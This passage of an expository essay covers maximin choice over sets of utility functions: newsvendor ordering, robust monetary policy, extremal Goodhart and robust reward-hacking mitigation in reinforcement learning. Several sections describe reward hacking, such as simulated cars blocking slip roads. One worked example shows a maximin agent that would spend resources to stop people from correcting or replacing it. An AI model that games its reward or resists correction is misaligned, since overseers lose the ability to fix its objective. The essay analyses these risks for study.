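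q − √((q − μ)² + σ²) and q + √((q − μ)² + σ²).

Fixing the mean and the variance allows an extreme distribution to have up to three values, by the bound for restricted averages given earlier, but the worst case here needs only two. Let η be the profit on a copy divided by its price, which is 0.8 for this magazine. Unless η is very low, the order with the highest guaranteed profit is

q* = μ + (σ/2)·(2η − 1)/√(η(1 − η)).

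The newsagent orders 115 copies. In the worst case, demand is 90 copies with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2, and her expected profit is $360. She orders more than the average demand because a missed sale costs her $4 and an unsold copy only $1. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) notes that the order falls below average demand when an unsold copy costs more than a missed sale.

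Demand for a real magazine isn't always either 90 or 140 copies. Das and colleagues quote a complaint by Wang, Glynn and Ye that worst-case distributions are often unrealistic, and reply that what matters in practice is the order. The order can be sensible even when the worst case is not. If demand were normally distributed, the best order would be 117 copies, almost the same as Scarf's 115. The two orders differ much more when the margin is very high. At η = 0.99, Scarf's formula gives 198 copies and the normal distribution gives 147. Das and colleagues show that Scarf's order is also exactly right for a censored Student's t distribution with infinite variance, which is smooth but makes very high demand much more common than the normal distribution does.

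The example also shows that one member can have all the weight in the least favourable mixture without determining the decision. The distribution on 90 and 140 has all the weight because it is the only binding member at the chosen order. But if it were certainly correct, every order from 90 to 140 copies would bring the same expected profit of $360. The newsagent avoids an order of 90 because other members of the set would then give lower profits, and her guarantee would fall to $329.

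With different numbers, one extreme distribution does determine the whole decision. Suppose the magazine costs $3 and the standard deviation of demand is 100. Under Scarf's rule, she then orders nothing, because if demand is zero half the time and 200 copies the other half, any order loses money on average. If demand instead follows an exponential distribution, a common model, with the same mean and standard deviation, she would order 51 copies and expect to earn about $47.

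Whether the worst-case demand distribution has only two values depends partly on how the newsagent evaluates profit. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) reports that two-value worst cases still occur in some risk-averse versions of Scarf's model. The paper's own version reweights probabilities according to how bad the outcomes are, and the worst-case demand can then spread over many values.

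### Four models of the euro area

Central bankers disagree about how the economy works, and a policy that suits one model may be dangerous in another. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, looked for a policy to limit the damage across four models used by the European Central Bank. In each model, the bank sets its interest rate by a formula with coefficients on the previous rate, inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and its normal level. The bank's loss is the variance of inflation, plus a chosen weight times the variance of the output gap, plus half the variance of changes in the interest rate.

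They judged the minimax policy by a method from the economist Christopher Sims. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims regards worst-case rules as shortcuts and objects that their users leave out the most important uncertainties, but he sees a use for them. Policymakers can work out which prior would make the minimax policy the best one on average, then ask whether they could believe it. If the prior obviously makes no sense, they should discard the results. If it seems reasonable, it may alert them to a view that is close to their own but leads to a very different decision. In the terms used here, Sims asks policymakers to inspect the weights that make up u*.

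For the euro area, nearly all the weight fell on a small model by Coenen and Wieland in which inflation is persistent. The rest fell on the Area-Wide Model, in which people's expectations depend mostly on the past, and the other two models had no weight. The table compares the minimax policy with the policy that minimizes the equally weighted average loss across all four models.

| Weight on output in the loss | Prior weight on the dominant model | Prior weight on the Area-Wide Model | Cut in worst-case loss | Rise in average loss |
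|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 7% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 7% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 7% | 6% |

Kuester and Wieland call the costs moderate, but the gain is also small, because equal weights already protect the bank against most of the worst case. The dominant model has by far the largest losses, so it contributes most to the average.

Those large losses also explain the dominance. When the bank follows the same interest-rate formula in all four models, the standard deviation of inflation is 2.2 percentage points in the dominant model and between 0.8 and 1.3 in the others. Inflation varies more in the dominant model than in the Area-Wide Model even under the formula designed for the dominant model. When the bank also cares about output, the Area-Wide Model's larger swings in output roughly balance this difference, which is why that model gets a small weight. The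 other two models never have the highest loss. A high loss means that the modelled economy is hard to control, and it doesn't make the model less credible than the others. A bank that considered the dominant model the best of the four would be happy to give it a weight of 1.000, but a bank that thought all four equally plausible would find that weight hard to defend.

The minimax policy looks worse when each model's result is compared with the best the bank could have achieved in that model. Kuester and Wieland express this shortfall as an equivalent rise in the standard deviation of inflation. Under the minimax policy, the shortfall is zero in the dominant model but between 0.57 and 0.77 percentage points in the Area-Wide Model. Under equal weights, it does not exceed 0.32 points in any model.

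How far one model dominates also depends on how the bank measures losses. Kuester and Wieland set the weight on output to 1 and replaced the squares in the loss function with higher powers, which penalize large deviations more heavily. The weight on the dominant model fell from 0.961 to 0.870 with fifth powers and to 0.782 with tenth powers. The Area-Wide Model gained the weight that the dominant model lost, because higher powers magnify its swings in output.

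Under the minimax policy, losses in the Area-Wide Model rise steeply if the bank reacts even slightly too strongly to its previous interest rate. The equal-weights policy leaves more room for error. Maximin provides no reason to leave that room, because a model with little or no weight affects the choice only once its loss reaches the highest in the set. A small change to the chosen policy can therefore cause a large loss, as in the charity's plan, where each extra unit of schooling would have lowered the guarantee by 1.7. Kuester and Wieland recommend a compromise between the minimax policy and an ordinary prior.

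### Can anyone call the boundary unlikely?

In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) works through a problem in which only the two ends of a range matter. Suppose inflation is 3 points above target, and each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers it by an unknown amount between 0.01 and 1.5 points. The robust response, which minimizes the largest possible miss, is to raise the rate by 3 divided by the midpoint of the range, or about 4 points. If the lower end is −0.01 instead, so that a higher rate might raise inflation slightly, the robust response is to do nothing. The largest possible miss is 2.96 points in the first case and 3 in the second. Moving one end of the range by 0.02 points therefore eliminates the entire rate increase, whatever the evidence about the values in between.

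The economist Lars Svensson made the general objection in 2007. He argued that if someone assigned probabilities to the models in the set, those on the boundary might turn out to be extremely improbable, and yet "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome of robust control."

Barlevy illustrates the objection with a puzzle that Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker lost in a forest knows that a straight road passes exactly one mile away, but not in which direction. She could walk a mile in any direction and then circle her starting point at that distance, which would take at most 7.28 miles. In 1957, Isbell found a path that guarantees she reaches the road within about 6.40 miles. But the path is designed for a hiker who tries every wrong direction first, so it leaves out shortcuts that would usually get her to the road sooner. She can't use Sims's test, because no prior over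 the road's direction makes this path the shortest on average. The minimax theorem doesn't apply either, because she must pick a single path and the set of single paths isn't convex.

Barlevy's main reply to Svensson is that people use worst-case rules when they have no probabilities, and without probabilities nobody can call the worst case unlikely. Barlevy also answers the objection that everyday experience might suggest the hiker won't try every wrong direction first. Many people's experience suggests otherwise, Barlevy argues, which is why Murphy's law, the joke that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, is popular.

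This protects a decision maker who knows nothing about the relative credibility of the models. It doesn't give her a reason to base her decision on the models at the boundary, since she can't call them likely either. And few sets are drawn up in complete ignorance. Barlevy notes that economists usually start from a benchmark model and include everything within some distance of it, and that one way to set the distance is to exclude models that past data would easily reject. The boundary models are then the ones the data came closest to rejecting. Their low support results from how the economist drew the set. The same is true of the corner of the box set where all 100 weights were at their lowest.

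For a set of utility functions, the reply also depends on why the set exists. If the functions are estimates of one person's values, some can be less probable than others, and Svensson's objection applies directly. If they are the honest views of different people, as with the charity's trustees, calling one of them "unlikely" has no clear meaning. The objection must then be that one person's view controls a decision that affects everyone.

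Barlevy also replies that a robust policy is rarely good in the worst case alone. Losses usually change gradually from one model to the next, so a policy that is best in the worst case should be nearly best in similar cases. A short calculation shows how far this goes for value sets. Let v be another member of U, and let d be the largest difference between the scores that v and u* give to any one option. The maximin option x* is best under u*, so for any other option y,

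v(x*) ≥ u*(x*) − d ≥ u*(y) − d ≥ v(y) − 2d.

The chosen option therefore loses at most 2d under v. This bound answers the objection that the policy suits only one point of the set. But it is of little use for members far from u*, where 2d may be larger than anything at stake, and it doesn't show how many members are close to u*. Kuester and Wieland's policy was almost ideal in the dominant model but did much worse in the Area-Wide Model. Barlevy adds that there may be no policy that does well in most of the set, and that without probabilities there is no clear reason to prefer one that does.

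Economists can also check whether implausible models are determining a particular result. Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, used data to measure how far a small model of the US economy might be wrong, and allowed only deviations the data made plausible. In many of their versions, the minimax policy was close to the one that minimized average loss, which suggests that implausible worst cases weren't determining the outcome.

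Some of Onatski and Williams's other results support Svensson's view. The most damaging deviations were often very slow changes in the economy, such as a lasting drift in inflation. The data measure the size of these changes poorly, and the model wasn't built to describe them. When Onatski and Williams considered only deviations with cycles of 6 to 32 quarters, the minimax policy became much less aggressive, while the average-loss policy changed far less.

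## Is this extremal Goodhart applied to the set?

Svensson objected that some models in the set may not belong there. A value set can also go wrong by leaving out the true utility function, v.

Whether a maximin agent runs into extremal Goodhart depends mostly on whether v is in the set. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of doubt that match these cases. Under ambiguity, a decision maker trusts that the correct model is in her set but doesn't know which one it is. Under misspecification, she accepts that the correct model may be outside the set.

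### When the set contains the true function

If v is in U, an option's lowest score can't be higher than its score under v. This means V(x) ≤ v(x) for every option, so v(x*) is at least V* however strong the optimization.

In the earlier example with the proxy x and the goal x − x²/100, an agent that can raise x to 1,000 leaves the goal at −9,000. Now suppose the designer doesn't know how quickly returns diminish, and uses a set that contains x, x − x²/50 and all their mixtures. The set includes the true goal, which is an equal mixture of the two. The lowest score in the set is always x − x²/50, which peaks at 12.5 when x is 25. The agent therefore picks 25, where the goal is worth 18.75, even if it can raise x to 1,000.

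When the designer draws the set from data, she can only be fairly confident that it contains v. The guarantee can fail only if v is outside the set, so if her method captures v 95 per cent of the time, the chosen option reaches its guaranteed value at least 95 per cent of the time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes the proof as an exercise. The exercise is about an agent that doesn't know how its actions affect what happens next, but the argument is the same for utility functions.

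The guaranteed value may be low, though, and the agent may miss much of the value available. In the example, the goal could have been worth 25, at x = 50. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) describes the usual aim as a set that is small but contains the true parameter. These two requirements conflict. Adding functions makes the set more likely to contain v, but it can lower V* and never raises it. If the designer adds x − x²/2 to be safe, the agent picks x = 1. The guaranteed value drops to 0.5 and the goal is worth 0.99, about 24 less than the maximum.

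Gaining options can make the outcome worse by the true standard. Suppose the only plan worth considering scores 10 under v and 1 under another member of the set. The agent then discovers a second plan that scores 2 under both. The guaranteed value rises from 1 to 2, so the agent switches, and the true value falls from 10 to 2. This resembles Goodhart's law, because the number the agent maximizes rises while the true value falls. But the true value can't fall below V*, and V* never falls when the agent gains options.

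### When the true function is missing

If v is outside the set, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how far the set's members overrate things. For each member u, find the option where u exceeds v by the most. Let e be the smallest of these largest excesses:

e = min over u in U of (max over x in X of [u(x) − v(x)]).

The bound follows in three steps.

1. Let u be the member for which the largest excess is e.
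2. Since u is in the set, u(x*) ≥ V*.
3. Since u exceeds v by at most e at every option, including x*, v(x*) ≥ u(x*) − e ≥ V* − e.

If v is in the set, taking u = v shows that e is at most zero, so the bound gives the earlier guarantee.

A single proxy is a set with one member, so the bound covers ordinary extremal Goodhart too. With the proxy x and the goal x − x²/100, e is 0.25 if the agent can reach 5, 25 if it can reach 50, and 100 if it can reach 100. The bound then gives 4.75, 25 and 0, which are the goal's exact values when the agent maximizes the proxy. A larger set has an advantage because e depends only on its best member, so if one function in the set stays close to v, e is small no matter how badly the others overrate things.

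As the agent gains options, e can rise but never fall, because a new option can't reduce any member's largest excess. If some member is within 1 of v for every possible outcome, e never exceeds 1, whatever the agent can do. But a designer rarely knows that her set has such a member, because she has usually compared her functions only on familiar outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures that it will guide, and the same advice applies to a set.

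Suppose an agent has 12 units of money to spend on a town's water system. It spends a units on pumps, b on pipes and c on filters, so a + b + c = 12. The town gets only as much clean water as the weakest part allows, so the true utility is min(a, b, c). The designers thought about pumps and pipes but forgot filters, so their set contains only a, b and all mixtures of the two.

The agent spends 6 units on pumps, 6 on pipes and nothing on filters. Its guaranteed value is 6, but the true value is 0, whereas an equal split would have been worth 4. The mixture with weight t on a and 1 − t on b exceeds the true utility by at most 12t or 12(1 − t), whichever is larger, and the agent reaches this maximum by spending everything on one part. The maximum is smallest at t = 1/2, where it equals 6, so e = 6. The bound is therefore 6 − 6 = 0, which equals the true value, so no stronger bound can hold for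 every problem with the same V* and e.

With 120 units, the agent chooses (60, 60, 0). The guaranteed value and e both rise to 60, while the true value stays at 0. An equal split would now be worth 40, so having ten times as much money has made the loss from the mistake ten times as large.

Adding members doesn't help if none of them depends on c. Suppose every member rises whenever a and b both rise. If a plan spends anything on filters, the agent can move half of that money to pumps and half to pipes. This raises every member's score, so the lowest score rises too. The agent therefore never buys filters, even if the set contains a thousand different views about pumps and pipes.

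Adding c to the set helps, because an equal split then has the highest worst-case score, 4, which is also its true value. But if the agent can use lotteries, it might instead pick one of the three parts at random and spend all 12 units on it. The expected amounts of a, b and c are then 4 each, so this plan has the same worst-case expected score as the equal split, even though the town is certain to get no water. Mixtures of a, b and c can't represent the town's need for all three parts together. The designers would have to add to the set min(a, b, c) itself, or something close to it.

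Knowing e would let the designers make a more accurate forecast, but it wouldn't improve the agent's choice, because subtracting e from every option's score doesn't change how the options rank. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing treatments when measures of benefit are unreliable. An allowance for error changes the ranking of policies only if it is larger for some policies than for others. To improve the choice, the designers would have to know that their set overrates plans without filters in particular, and if they knew that, they could add filters to the set.

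### What happens to whatever the set leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a related result for a single proxy. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The agent's proxy depends on only some of the attributes. If the agent settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

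Their theorem assumes that the proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The lowest score in the water example, min(a, b), doesn't meet this assumption, because at a = 5 and b = 6, spending more on pipes alone leaves it at 5. The conclusion still holds, because the maximin plan also maximizes the least-favourable utility, (a + b)/2, which does meet the assumption.

In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for any level of utility, the agent ends up below it if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. They assumed that the feasible states at or above any given level of utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

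Suppose the town already has a working system with 100 units in each part, and a, b and c count changes to it. The agent is allowed to sell the old filters. It sells all of them, so c = −100, and splits the proceeds and its 12 units equally between pumps and pipes, so a and b are both 56. The guaranteed value is 56, but the true utility is −100, because the town has lost all its clean water. In this case, the more the agent can sell, the higher the guaranteed value and the lower the true utility.

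In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it implies harm only if omitted attributes could fall far enough, and perhaps they can't. In Neth's example, two features x and y can't be negative, 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, and the true value is x + y. An agent that starts at (2, 2) and maximizes only x ends up near (4.25, 0), which raises the true value slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though a proxy can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

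Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy never leads to a best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every available state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today's, so maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

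These conditions help show how much the water example depends on the true utility function. The table compares the agent's plan with an equal split under three utility functions the designers might have missed.

| True utility | (6, 6, 0) | (4, 4, 4) | (60, 60, 0) | (40, 40, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a, b, c) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| √a + √b + √c | 4.90 | 6.00 | 15.49 | 18.97 |
| a + b + c | 12 | 12 | 120 | 120 |

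Minimal Balance holds in the first two rows but fails in the third, where money is equally useful everywhere and forgetting filters does no harm. In the second row, whether the agent does harm depends on the starting point. The true value falls from 6 to 4.90 if the town starts with 4 units in each part, but rises from 4.24 to 4.90 if it starts with 2 in each part and the rest unspent. So the same omission can cause a disaster, a moderate loss or no harm, and designers who forgot about filters would have trouble telling which.

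A short trial may not reveal the problem either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only the first two. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first and then falls. Neth points out that the theorems describe where optimization ends, and that predicting how soon true utility starts to fall would require further assumptions about the path optimization takes.

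Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower limit on how much information about the true goal a fixed reward function must contain if a very capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold. The limit is a constant divided by the chance that the agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome. The constant depends on the threshold and on how well an agent would do with a goal unrelated to the true one. With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the unrelated goal, the constant is about 2.3 bits. If the chance is one in a billion, the reward function must then contain at least about 2.3 billion bits about the true goal.

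This theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, which is rarely true. In a second version, similar outcomes can share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the limit would often still be very high. Neither version applies directly to maximin, because both require a reward function that doesn't depend on the environment, whereas the least-favourable utility changes with the options. But a short list of utility functions also contains limited information about a huge number of outcomes, so using a list doesn't obviously avoid the problem.

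More encouragingly, they also show that under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, an agent can do better than one that knows nothing, given a suitable reward function and a suitable penalty for moving away from a default way of acting. In their model, then, a flawed objective is dangerous mainly when it is strongly optimized.

### Thorough about the wrong question

The designers' set in the water example covers every possible weighting of pumps against pipes but fixes the weight on filters at zero. Sims saw the same pattern in the minimax studies of monetary policy that existed in 2001. Those studies covered errors in the coefficients of models that describe the economy near its normal state, which Sims called a "narrow, technically convenient, uncontroversial range of deviations".

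Sims thought two other uncertainties were more important: whether inflation has a lasting effect on output, and whether the economy could fall into a deflationary spiral that a central bank can't stop. The three studies he discussed all left out the lower limit on interest rates at about zero and the role of taxes and public spending in determining prices. They also treated output above its normal level as just as bad as output below it. A central bank could follow a policy that does well in every model of this kind and still aim for such low inflation that it risks losing control of prices.

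Sims also showed that a convenient way of writing a model can hide the larger part of an uncertainty. Suppose a policymaker wants to achieve y, and setting her instrument to x produces ax, where a has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.25. To minimize the expected squared miss, she should set x to y/1.25 = 0.8y. If y is normally 10, she should normally choose 8. But economists often write such models in terms of deviations from a normal state calculated without uncertainty, in which x is 10. If they allow for uncertainty only in the deviations, they conclude that when y rises by 1, x should rise by 0.8 instead of 1. This corrects the response to the change by 0.2 but leaves the normal setting of x at 10, which is 2 too high.

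Sims warns that talk of robustness can lead people to pay less attention to the awkward, controversial uncertainties. This risk may be greater with a value set than with a single proxy, because most people know that one number leaves things out, but a long list of utility functions can look complete.

One response is to make the decision rule account for doubt about the set. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) describes someone who has a set of models but fears that none of them is correct. She also considers models outside the set, but adds a penalty to their scores that grows with their distance from it, so more distant models affect her choice less. In the paper's terms, someone who applies plain maximin to the set is neutral towards misspecification, because she acts as if nothing outside the set mattered.

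Their theory is about probabilities, but the idea also works for the water system. Suppose the designers add min(a, b, c) to the set with a penalty of 6, so that the agent treats its score as 6 higher than it is. With 12 units, the agent still chooses (6, 6, 0), where the penalized score is 6. With 120 units, it chooses (42, 42, 36), which has a true value of 36 out of a possible 40. A fixed penalty matters less as scores grow, so here the protection improves as the agent gains resources.

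This still requires the designers to think of a function that depends on filters. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues can consider every probability distribution because they start with a complete list of possible states of the world, but nobody has a similar list of everything that might matter.

### A member that should not be there

The opposite mistake is to include a function w that nobody has reason to believe. If v is also in the set, the guarantee still holds, but the agent may waste resources. Suppose three people each value one project, and the set contains their functions a, b and c. The designer adds d, the amount that goes to a fourth project with no real value. The agent now splits the 12 units equally among four projects, so each person's project gets 3 instead of 4. With 120 units, each gets 30 instead of 40. The loss is a quarter of the total in both cases, and each person's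 score still rises as the agent gains resources. An unfounded function does more damage if it is the exact opposite of a true one, as in the earlier case of v and −v.

An agent that plans ahead may also try to stop people from correcting the mistake. Suppose people discover that w is wrong and intend to replace the agent with one that doesn't use it. If they succeed, the outcome will score 10 under v and 0 under w. If the agent prevents them, the outcome will score 4 under both. Maximin favours preventing them, because that raises the lowest score from 0 to 4. The true value falls from 10 to 4, though the guarantee still holds.

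Setting every function to zero at the status quo removes this incentive if the status quo includes the replacement. Letting people go ahead then scores 0 under both functions, while preventing them scores −6 under v and +4 under w, so the agent lets them go ahead. This protection depends on v being in the set. If the replacement would pursue something that no function in the set values, none of them penalizes stopping it.

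The water system shows how this can happen even when the set has no unfounded member. Suppose people notice that the agent never buys filters and plan to add c to its set, after which it would spend 4 units on each part. The agent could instead spend 2 units on preventing the change and 5 each on pumps and pipes. Compared with the status quo, a and b are each 1 higher, so this plan ranks higher under maximin, although the town gets no clean water. The agent would give up any amount below 4 units to prevent the correction, or any amount below 40 if it had 120 units.

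This incentive exists only if the agent's plans extend past the correction and it has some way to interfere. But it threatens an obvious remedy for omissions, which is to keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a person can get steady improvement by repeatedly giving the agent a new proxy that covers the attributes most worth increasing at the time. The method works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. They stress that the agent must also leave the person able to change the proxy. Neth adds that the method requires people to measure every attribute at some point, and if they could do that, they would have less need for a proxy.

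### Does the name fit?

A set that lacks the true function can fail in the way extremal Goodhart describes. Suppose the town has always divided its water budget equally, with totals between 6 and 12 units. Then min(a, b) and min(a, b, c) have always been equal, so in the town's records the lowest score in the set is a perfect measure of clean water. An agent free to choose the shares picks (6, 6, 0), where the measure fails completely. One could also call the water case causal Goodhart, because the link between pumps, pipes and clean water held only while the town kept the shares equal.

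Even then, the damage varies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls Goodhart's law benign when optimizing a proxy harder still serves the goal, weak when further optimization becomes useless, and strong when it does harm. The paper uses these terms for random errors with different tails, but the water system has a rough counterpart of each. If the true utility is a + b + c, more money still helps. If it is min(a, b, c), more money is useless. If the agent can also sell the old filters, greater power does harm.

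The term "extremal Goodhart" fits poorly when v is in the set. The agent then maximizes a worst-case score that never exceeds an option's true value, so no option is overrated. Adding options can still lead the agent to a worse outcome, as in the example with two plans, but the outcome's true value is always at least the highest worst-case score, which never falls as options are added. A single proxy provides no such lower limit unless it never overrates any option.

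Calling this Goodhart "applied to the set" is also misleading because it suggests that the agent exploits the set's most extreme members. Those members mostly steer the agent away from options. In the water example, a and b decide the plan, and neither is extreme or doubtful, since pumps and pipes do matter. The harm comes from a function that the designers left out.

Leaving the true function out of the set can therefore make the agent too bold, and the damage may keep growing with the agent's power. Including an unfounded function makes the agent too cautious or wasteful, but the outcome still scores at least V* on the true function. So a designer who is unsure whether a function belongs in the set has some reason to include it, as long as the guaranteed value stays high enough for the agent to be useful.

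A maximin agent still chooses as if it had a single objective, and more options give it more ways to reach outcomes that objective overrates. For the water system, the objective is (a + b)/2, and an agent that maximized only that function wouldn't buy filters either.

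## What happens when AI systems are trained against a set of rewards?

AI developers run the same risk as the fictional town that forgot filters whenever they train a system on a reward that leaves something out. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward for each action and adjusts its policy to get more. The reward is usually a proxy for the true goal, and reward hacking means getting a high reward in ways that serve that goal badly. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wanted and has the agent plan cautiously across the rewards that remain plausible. More recent methods apply maximin during training.

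### Why proxies fail at the boundary

The earlier results about maximin need a convex option set and linear scores, and reinforcement learning has both. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. With finitely many states and actions, these lists form a convex polytope. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. Every reward function is linear on this polytope.

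This explains how a proxy can work at first and fail later. Suppose the charity has a budget of 10, so that a + 2b can't exceed 10. Its proxy is 2a + b and its true goal is a + 3b. If it starts with nothing and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it buys two units of health work for each unit of schooling. When the money runs out, it has 5 units of health work and 2.5 of schooling, and the true score has risen from 0 to 12.5. It can then raise the proxy further only by replacing schooling with health work. When no schooling is left, the proxy has risen from 12.5 to 20 and the true score has fallen from 12.5 to 10.

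In a polytope with many faces, the path changes direction each time it meets a new face, and the true score may start to fall after any of these turns. The risk grows with the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested many small simulated worlds and pairs of rewards. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true score peaked and then fell as optimization of the proxy continued. They derived a rule for stopping before the fall and a training method that maximizes the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain.

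### A set based on correlation

A worst-case method needs a set of rewards, and one way to define that set is to ask why the proxy looked good. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually imagine typical behaviour and choose a measure that tracks their goal when agents behave that way. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizes such a proxy and ends up with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

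One environment that Laidlaw and colleagues studied is a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars mix with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy includes average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. In all five environments, plain optimization of the proxy produced a lower true reward than the reference policy did.

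Their remedy, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), subtracts a penalty that grows as the agent's occupancy measure moves away from the reference policy's. With a well-chosen penalty, the true reward rose above the reference level in all five environments. Penalizing only differences in actions failed in two, including a simulation of insulin treatment, where giving slightly less insulin each time can eventually lead to very different blood sugar levels.

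ORPO still optimizes a single proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent against every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They scale each reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy, so the reference policy scores zero under every reward in the set, as the status quo does in the low-impact design.

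### The worst reward for a policy

Let P be the proxy, scaled in the same way, and let m be the agent's average value of P. For each state-action pair, let L be how often the agent visits it divided by how often the reference policy does. The χ² divergence is the average of L² under the reference policy, minus 1. We can derive the lowest score in four steps.

1. Every reward in the set equals rP + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with P under the reference policy.
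2. The agent's score under that reward is rm plus √(1 − r²) times its average of Z.
3. The agent's average of Z is the reference policy's average of L·Z. Because of the conditions on Z, this depends only on the part of L that a constant and P can't explain, which is L − 1 − mP.
4. The score is lowest when Z points directly away from that part, whose length is √(χ² − m²). So V = rm − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²).

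Liu and colleagues derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. Like the ellipsoid formula, it subtracts a multiple of a length from an estimate. The worst reward penalizes whatever the agent does more often than the reference policy does, beyond what the proxy explains.

This set isn't convex, because fixing the variance puts all its members at the same distance from rP, like points on the surface of a ball. Filling in the ball adds only mixtures of those members, so no policy's lowest score changes. Every original member is an extreme point of the filled ball. The proxy isn't in the original set unless r = 1, but its scaled-down copy rP, which ranks all policies the same way, is at the centre of the ball.

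Suppose an agent can give four answers, with proxy rewards of −1, −1, 1 and 1. The reference policy picks each equally often, and r = 0.8. If the agent splits its choices equally between the third and fourth answers, m and χ² are both 1, so the penalty is zero and V = 0.8. If it always gives the fourth answer, m is still 1 but χ² is 3, and V = 0.8 − 0.6√2 ≈ −0.05. Both policies earn the same proxy reward. But under some rewards in the set, the third answer scores high and the fourth scores slightly below the reference average, so always giving the fourth is risky.

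The penalty is zero whenever the agent changes the frequency of each action in proportion to that action's proxy reward, as the equal division does. ORPO still penalizes this change, because it doesn't subtract m² from χ². The bound behind ORPO therefore guarantees an improvement of only 0.5 for the equal division, although the exact worst-case improvement is 0.8.

### Where the reference policy never goes

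The correlation is an average over the reference policy's behaviour, so rewards can be arbitrarily low in places that policy never visits. Rewards are also only loosely limited in places it rarely visits. If the reference policy takes an action once in a million times and the agent takes it once in a hundred, χ² is about 100 or more. With r = 0.8 and m near zero, the agent then scores about six standard deviations below the reference policy under the worst reward.

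An exact maximin agent would therefore never go where the reference policy doesn't, even if the best options are there. Liu and colleagues prove that if the agent goes only where the reference policy goes, and the set contains the true reward, then the agent's true improvement on the reference policy is at least V standard deviations of the true reward.

A complex simulation has too many states to list, so a second neural network estimates L by learning to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO program trained this network too little. With that program, the agent in the traffic simulation spent 0.038 per cent of its time in situations that the network flagged as new. Training the network more thoroughly cut this to 0.018 per cent, and both of Liu and colleagues' own methods cut it to zero.

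Liu and colleagues left these situations out of the worst-case scores because any policy that entered one would otherwise score minus infinity. This makes the scores higher than the theory allows, especially for agents that stray into these situations most. In two of the simulations, the network flagged nothing for any method. Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have failed to recognize rare events.

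### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested their methods with five random seeds in each of the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues had used:

- the motorway;
- a pandemic in which the agent sets lockdown rules;
- insulin treatment for a simulated patient with diabetes;
- a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler;
- a language model trained by RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and one about a hundred times larger as the true reward.

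Every agent was trained only on the proxy. The table compares the original ORPO, ORPO with the better-trained network, the max-min method and a linear version that uses known features. True rewards are in their original units (thousands for insulin). Worst-case scores are in standard deviations, and the reference policy's worst-case score is zero by construction.

| Environment and measure | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, better network | Max-min | Linear max-min |
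|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, true reward | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Traffic, worst case | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic, true reward | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Pandemic, worst case | 0 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Insulin, true reward | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Insulin, worst case | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
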